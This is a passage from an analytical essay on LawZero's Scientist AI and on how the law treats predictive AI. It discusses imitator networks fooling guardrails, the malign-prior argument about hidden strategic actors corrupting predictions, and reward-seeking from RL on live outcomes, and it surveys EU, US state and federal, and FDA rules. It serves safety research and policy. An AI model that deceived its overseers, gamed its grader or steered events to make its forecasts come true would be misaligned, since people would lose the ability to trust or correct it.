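Bengio and colleagues try to make the system use the reporter's answers to reach its conclusions. The final answer depends on the probabilities that the Predictor assigns to the Explainer's hidden statements, and training propagates errors back through those statements. A plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion therefore raises the loss.

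In the vault example, suppose the Predictor gives a 0.9 probability that a screen covers the lens, and a 0.95 probability that the diamond is gone if so. The overall probability that the diamond is gone must then be at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Reporting a 0.9 probability that the diamond is present would contradict this, and training would penalise the contradiction.

The Predictor would avoid this, though, if it answered every question as the guard would. It would give the screen a probability of 0.01 and the theft a similar one, so its answers would agree with one another. But the rest of the data is evidence against the guard's view. The scale recorded a sudden loss of weight, a dealer in another city sold a matching stone, and the insurer opened an inquiry. A theft explains all of these, whereas they would be coincidences if the guard were right. The method should therefore work best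 when hidden facts leave traces in the training records.

Bengio and colleagues concede that ELK is "not fully resolved". A network could hold beliefs in a form that never appears in the Explainer's statements. It might then use an unstated representation of the theft to predict the insurer's inquiry, while its worded answers stay conventional. They say their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution, because a hidden optimiser would either show up in the explanations or need coordinated errors, which they argue are rare.

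That reply seems weakest against an imitator. An imitator doesn't need goals, or any coordination between its errors, because the errors all come from its habit of answering as a person would. A guardrail with this habit would approve whatever its human supervisors would have approved, so it would add little protection against an agent that could deceive them.

### Hypotheses with agents inside

An honest network could also mislead people if the posterior it approximates is itself a problem. Christiano's argument about the universal prior, which Hubinger used against microscope AI, raises this possibility. That prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so its predictions depend mostly on the shortest programs that fit the data.

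A program could predict the vault camera's output by simulating our universe. It would need the laws of physics and directions for finding that camera. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 600 bits and the directions 400. A rival program simulates a different universe, where intelligent beings evolve under simpler laws that take 500 bits. The beings realise that predictors elsewhere may be running programs like the one simulating them, and they choose to output the data streams that matter most to somebody's decisions. Because the beings do much of the searching, the remaining directions might take 450 bits.

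The rival then totals 950 bits against 1,000, so it gets 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as much weight. If it needed 1,050 bits, it would get 2⁵⁰ times less. Nobody knows the real lengths, and observations don't settle the matter, because the beings can reproduce the true data perfectly until there is a prediction they want to corrupt.

One reply is that this isn't really an attack. If sound reasoning gives weight to the idea that someone is simulating us and will interfere, people should believe it too, and the prediction only reflects that. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reports that its author once held roughly this view but has partly given it up. The reply also applies only to people who accept the prior. Anyone who thinks a preference for short programs is a convenience, not a guide to what exists, will consider the corrupted prediction wrong.

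Other replies concern the universal prior. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a different language could make the malign programs longer or shorter relative to the others. The prior is also impossible to compute, and critics doubt that beings inside one of its programs could understand a predictor so much more powerful than themselves. Defenders of the argument answer that influencing a system is far easier than running it.

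The practical reply seems the strongest for real neural networks. No network can simulate a universe, so this form of the argument doesn't transfer directly. But a network could still represent the idea that someone clever chose its data, which takes little compute and doesn't require simulating anyone. Hubinger and colleagues had a similar worry about language models that consider whether a hidden superintelligence wrote a web page.

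Scientist AI's prior also favours short descriptions and doesn't rule out any causal model, so the argument applies to its ideal posterior, at least in principle. Bengio and colleagues mention a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor, and again answer that harm would require a network to depart from the posterior in a rare pattern. But if the posterior includes the strategic actor, a network can do harm by matching the posterior. Safety then depends on their separate requirement that the exact posterior be safe behind its guardrail. Developers would have to establish that some other way, for example by examining the prior.

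### An experiment that would separate the views

Experiments can test these disagreements, except the one about the malign prior, which depends on an ideal that nobody can build. The puzzle study shows that researchers can build an artificial world small enough to calculate the correct posterior exactly. Simulated authors could write about such a world, some of them with ulterior motives, such as sellers who always praise their own goods. All the authors and the program that labels answers would make the same mistake about one group of facts. The records would still contain enough indirect evidence for the exact posterior to give that mistake a low probability.

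Researchers would then train networks from scratch on that material, varying whether the text is raw or attributed to its authors and whether training stops at prediction or continues with RL that rewards agreement with the labels. They would ask each network plainly worded questions under many prompts, before and after planting opposing beliefs about the grader.

| Result | View it would support |
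|---|---|
| Networks trained on raw text favour the sellers under unrelated prompts, and those trained on attributed text do not | Goals come from imitation, and contextualization reduces them |
| Only the networks trained with RL change their answers with their beliefs about the grader | Reward-seeking comes from RL, even when the reward is for accuracy |
| All networks repeat the shared mistake | Fitting the records is not enough to avoid answering as people would |
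| Networks trained on attributed text, without RL, reject the mistake | LawZero's account of how a predictor learns what is true |

Repeating the RL runs with more kinds of questions but the same total compute would test the prediction about variety. The corpus would have to include text about graders and rewards, and the networks would have to be large enough to use it. Otherwise, like the program with the spinning boat, they could not seek reward however they were trained.

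## How the law classifies systems that only predict

No major AI law classifies a system by its training signal. Two forecasting systems with the same use, output and scale fall into the same legal class, even if one learned from records of past floods and the other is rewarded based on what happens after it publishes a forecast. Legislators have mostly classified systems by their purpose and the computing power used to train them, and a few provisions also mention autonomy. The training signal comes up mainly in rules on documentation and on systems that keep learning after release.

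### Predictions in the EU's definition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the text as amended in July, contains the current definition, under which an AI system works out from its input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can affect the physical world or a digital one. The definition does not require the system to act on the world itself, so a system whose flood forecasts lead operators to open a gate seems to qualify.

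The definition covers implicit objectives as well as explicit ones, so a developer could not easily avoid it by arguing that a predictor has no goals. The Act's preamble describes machine learning as learning from data how to achieve certain objectives, and fitting probabilities to records is presumably one such objective.

Meeting the definition has few consequences on its own. The Act bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems closely and requires that people be told when they are dealing with certain other systems, such as chatbots, that these are AI. It imposes no obligations on the rest. According to a Q&A from the European Commission, the EU's executive, this last group was estimated at 85% of all systems when the Act was first proposed.

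The Act also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. LawZero's current work on Scientist AI should fall under these exemptions. The pre-market exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tested a forecaster on the public while training it on the results could lose that exemption.

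The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, much as Scientist AI's Predictor needs a scaffold before anyone can use it. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of systems and models cover them. That may change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible topic for its work in November.

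### General-purpose models and computing power

Developers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many distinct tasks well. The definition mentions one kind of training, though only as an example: self-supervision, in which the right answers come from the data itself, as in next-word prediction. The kind of training that janus considered safe is therefore, if anything, typical of the models the Act regulates.

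Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and they allow exceptions for models that are unusually narrow or unusually general.

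Their examples include a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to simulate weather or physical systems. It is not a general-purpose model, because it generates neither language nor images from text and does only a narrow set of tasks. A chess model trained with the same number of operations is also excluded for the same reasons. The test puts the goal-directed chess model and the nearly non-agentic simulation model in the same category, so it does not measure agency.

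Scientist AI would probably be a general-purpose model, because users could get text from its Predictor one word at a time and its Explainer produces statements in language. Even if the Commission decided that neither counts as generating language, the exception for unusually general models would probably apply.

The test also has an odd result for forecasters that start from an existing model. Under the guidelines, a company that trains someone else's model further takes on the duties of a model developer if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. Qwen3-32B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is about 2.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose a company trains the model on 5,120 live questions, with four attempts of 10,000 tokens at each question.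 Generating and learning from those attempts takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/40,000 of the threshold. The company could therefore change what the model is rewarded for, from predicting recorded text to scoring well on events it may influence, without crossing the threshold.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

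The Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly on the basis of its agency. The criteria in the European Commission's *Recital 111* include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools, along with its training data, number of users and kinds of output. According to the Commission's page on agents, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". But these criteria can only bring a smaller model under the stricter rules. A very large predictor with no tools is still above the threshold, so a non-agentic design does not automatically qualify a model for lighter rules.

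### High-risk uses

A system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for the listed uses apply from December 2027 and the rules for products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

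Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidelines that the Commission published in May. Under these guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. A Predictor offered for any factual question would therefore be high-risk unless its provider excluded those uses.

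Karnofsky's case for tool AI rested on replacing "execute" with "display", so that a person makes the decision. Under the draft guidelines, that change does not lower a system's class, because human involvement does not change what the system is for, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The Act has an exemption for preparatory tasks, but Mayer Brown notes that a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and does not qualify. Software that finds a job applicant's certificates for a recruiter could be exempt, but software that gives the applicant a 0.7 chance of doing well in the job would not be, even if the recruiter makes every decision. The Act also denies the exemption to any listed system that profiles people, and profiling includes predicting things about them.

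The same forecaster can be high-risk in one use and not in another. The list includes safety components in the supply of water and electricity, and the draft guidelines count detecting harmful situations as a safety function, but not improving efficiency. If the dam is part of a town's water supply, a flood forecaster sold to warn its operators is probably high-risk. The same forecaster sold to help them choose when to generate electricity probably is not, provided that its failure would not endanger anyone. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, reports, among other examples, that monitoring gas concentrations in explosive environments is a safety function and forecasting crop yields is not.

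### Predictions the EU prohibits

A system can be illegal even if it only returns a number. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban would cover a Predictor that gives a named person a 0.12 chance of committing a burglary this year based only on a psychological profile, even if that probability matches the Bayesian posterior exactly and the system cannot act on it. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

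This is a sensible limit on what proponents can claim for non-agentic AI. Their safety argument is about systems that pursue goals, but this ban protects people from unfair treatment by institutions that use predictions, a danger that better training would not remove.

Another ban covers AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour and causing significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that a network has goals. But the ban may not cover the forecaster that starts a bank run by publishing a 0.95 chance of failure. Publishing that forecast makes it correct, so it is hard to call deceptive. The harm comes from choosing one self-fulfilling forecast over another, and the Act has no specific rule about that.

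### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of *frontier models*, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's approach closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

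Computing power and revenue decide who must comply with these laws, so a large enough predictor counts as a frontier model like any agent. Autonomy matters in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
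- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A system that only answers questions could meet the first condition, since an honest and accurate answer about making a nerve agent is expert help. The other two conditions mainly describe AI agents. A bank run caused by a published forecast could easily cost more than $1 billion, but it does not seem to fit any of the three conditions.

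### The federal bills and a model's "actions"

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026, but members had proposed three serious bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

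Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) covers the original July version, H.R. 9925, which Trahan has since revised. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could examine how a company scores its models, although the proposal mainly concerns dangerous capabilities.

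The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Whether that liability would cover a forecast depends on what counts as an action, which is hard to decide for different reasons in the cases of the bank, the dam and the guardrail.

If a newspaper publishes a system's forecast and depositors empty a bank, the depositors acted, and the developer intended the system's forecasts to be published. To hold the developer liable, a court would have to treat publication itself as an action against the bank. If a scaffold opens a dam's gates because of a bad forecast, the scaffold acted, but the model only supplied a number, and another company may have written the scaffold. If Scientist AI's guardrail wrongly approves another company's agent, the agent acts and the guardrail fails to stop it. On a narrow reading, the developer of the predictor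 might escape liability in all three cases. A broad reading could make a weather service liable for every costly false alarm.

American courts have faced a similar question about books. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable under product liability law to readers who relied on it and fell seriously ill. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like technical instruments. A newspaper forecast resembles the book, but a probability that software uses every hour to set floodgates is much closer to the chart. Legislators who want liability to reach such forecasts would be safer writing "outputs" as well as "actions" into the bill and specifying who is responsible when software acts on those outputs.

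### Software that informs a doctor

US medical law distinguishes software that informs a decision from software that makes one. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a professional's decisions and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

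Unlike the EU's draft guidelines, this test gives legal weight to human judgement, but only if the human can really exercise it. A Predictor that returned only a probability would have difficulty meeting the last condition. The Explainer's statements could help if a doctor had the time and knowledge to check them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption strictly in 2022. Under its guidance, software counted as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or warned of an emergency such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A January 2026 revision relaxed parts of this approach, including the treatment of some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Whether software is exempt still depends on its input, its use and the explanation it gives, not on how its developers trained it.

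Once software counts as a device, its manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA describing future changes and how it will retrain and test the software. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Suppose a sepsis predictor warns a doctor, who treats the patient in time. If the manufacturer then records the case as "no sepsis" in its training data, the next version will be trained to treat the warning as a false alarm. The same problem arises with the flood forecast that leads operators to lower the reservoir. The retraining plan is a natural place for the manufacturer to explain how it will handle such cases.

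### Proposals to regulate by degree of agency

Some proposals would make agency a legal category. United Nations University's *Beyond AGI*, an article about Scientist AI, lists a requirement for non-agentic designs in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance. In their milder executive summary, Bengio and colleagues hope that policymakers will invest in safer paths.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a more detailed proposal in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre describes the most dangerous AI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes stricter requirements for systems that have more of these traits. A system weak in all three would face no requirements. One strong in two would need registration, independent audits and a *safety case*, a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. A system strong in all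 three would need much stricter approval, and Aguirre would prohibit any that also exceeded a cap on computing power, such as 10²⁷ operations in training.

This would give developers a reason to build non-agentic AI, which current law hardly does. A capable Scientist AI would be strong in generality and intelligence but weak in autonomy, so it would avoid the strictest requirements as long as it stayed under the cap. A weather model, though very good at its task, would be strong in at most one of the three.

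One objection is that a scaffold can quickly change a system's class. A developer could register a predictor as strong in two respects, and a customer could then add a planning loop that makes the combined system strong in all three. Regulators would miss this change if they classified only the model. They could instead classify each model by the most autonomous system anyone could build from it, but a predictor would then get the same treatment as an agent, and its developer would get no regulatory benefit from the safer design.

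Classifying the model and the deployed system separately seems better. Lu and Bengio treat the boundary of an assessment as relative, so an assessor can examine a model alone, then with its scaffold, and then both inside a larger system. EU law already does something similar, because a customer who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties. Whoever adds the loop would likewise have to show that the new system is safe.

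The training signal would suit the first of these assessments well. A scaffold changes a system's abilities within minutes, but it does not change what the model was rewarded for. Only further training can change that, and the developer can record that training.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these rules to three systems released commercially. It assumes that training the Scientist AI Predictor took more than 10²⁶ operations and that the forecaster is Qwen3-32B with a short period of further training on live outcomes. The classifications are interpretations of the rules, not official decisions.

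| Rule | Scientist AI Predictor | Forecaster trained on live outcomes | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Met, once it has an interface | Met | Met |
| EU general-purpose model | Probably | Yes, but the original developer keeps the model duties | No |
| EU systemic risk | Presumed | Not presumed | No |
| EU high-risk system | Yes, unless the provider excludes listed uses | The same | Only for uses such as safety warnings in listed infrastructure |
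| California's SB 53 | Covered, with fewer duties if revenue is $500 million or less | Too little computing power | Not general-purpose |
| FDA device rules | Depend on medical use and reviewable reasons | The same | Do not apply |
| Aguirre's three properties | Strong in generality and intelligence | Strong mainly in generality | Strong in one at most |
| Effect of the training signal on the class | None | None | None |

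Of the three systems, only the forecaster could be rewarded in training for changing the world, yet several of these rules impose fewer duties on it than on the Predictor. That is defensible in terms of capability, because a much larger model could do more harm. But it means that nobody has to check the forecaster's incentives when it enters the market.

### Making the training signal count

The July amendments to the AI Act list a system's "training" among the factors that can make it illegal, but only in the new bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. Under those bans, training matters as a sign of what the system will foreseeably produce. The amended Act also permits the use of sensitive personal data to look for bias, and specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

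Article 15 of the Act is more relevant to forecasters. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. A system that forecasts bank panics and retrains on the panics it caused is a clear example of this feedback loop. However, the rule addresses bias in the data rather than the reward a system gets for causing a predictable outcome, and it applies only to high-risk systems.

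The most useful existing requirement is for documentation. Developers of general-purpose models must describe their training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", and the Commission's AI Office can request this record. Some open-source models are exempt. Developers of high-risk systems must keep similar records. "Accuracy" would be a truthful answer for a forecaster trained on recorded outcomes and for one trained on live outcomes, so regulators would need more detail to tell them apart. They could ask for:

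- the source of the right answers at each stage of training, such as human ratings, automatic checks or observed events
- whether each outcome was settled before the model answered and, if not, who could have seen the answer and acted on it
- how the developer chose between checkpoints and designs, and whether their effects on users or events played any part
- how the developer labelled unclear or missing outcomes
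- which later training data include events that earlier forecasts may have influenced.

A developer could fill in most of this from records it needs anyway. Time-stamped copies of forecasts and datasets would let an auditor confirm that an outcome came before the answer, and the auditor could rerun a sample of training steps to check that the developer used the scores it recorded. Without such checks, there would be only the developer's word that the documents were accurate. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties under the AI Act already rest on companies' own declarations, and asking for the capacity to verify them. In the United States, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, who could also examine training signals.

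Training records could also affect how the AI Act classifies a model. The Act allows the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The developer of a Scientist AI could submit evidence that no training signal depended on the effects of its predictions. But the Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities and reach, so this evidence would probably not be enough for a predictor as capable as the leading models. An honest answer about how to make a nerve agent would still be dangerous, and a training record cannot show that the network learned only what its training rewarded.
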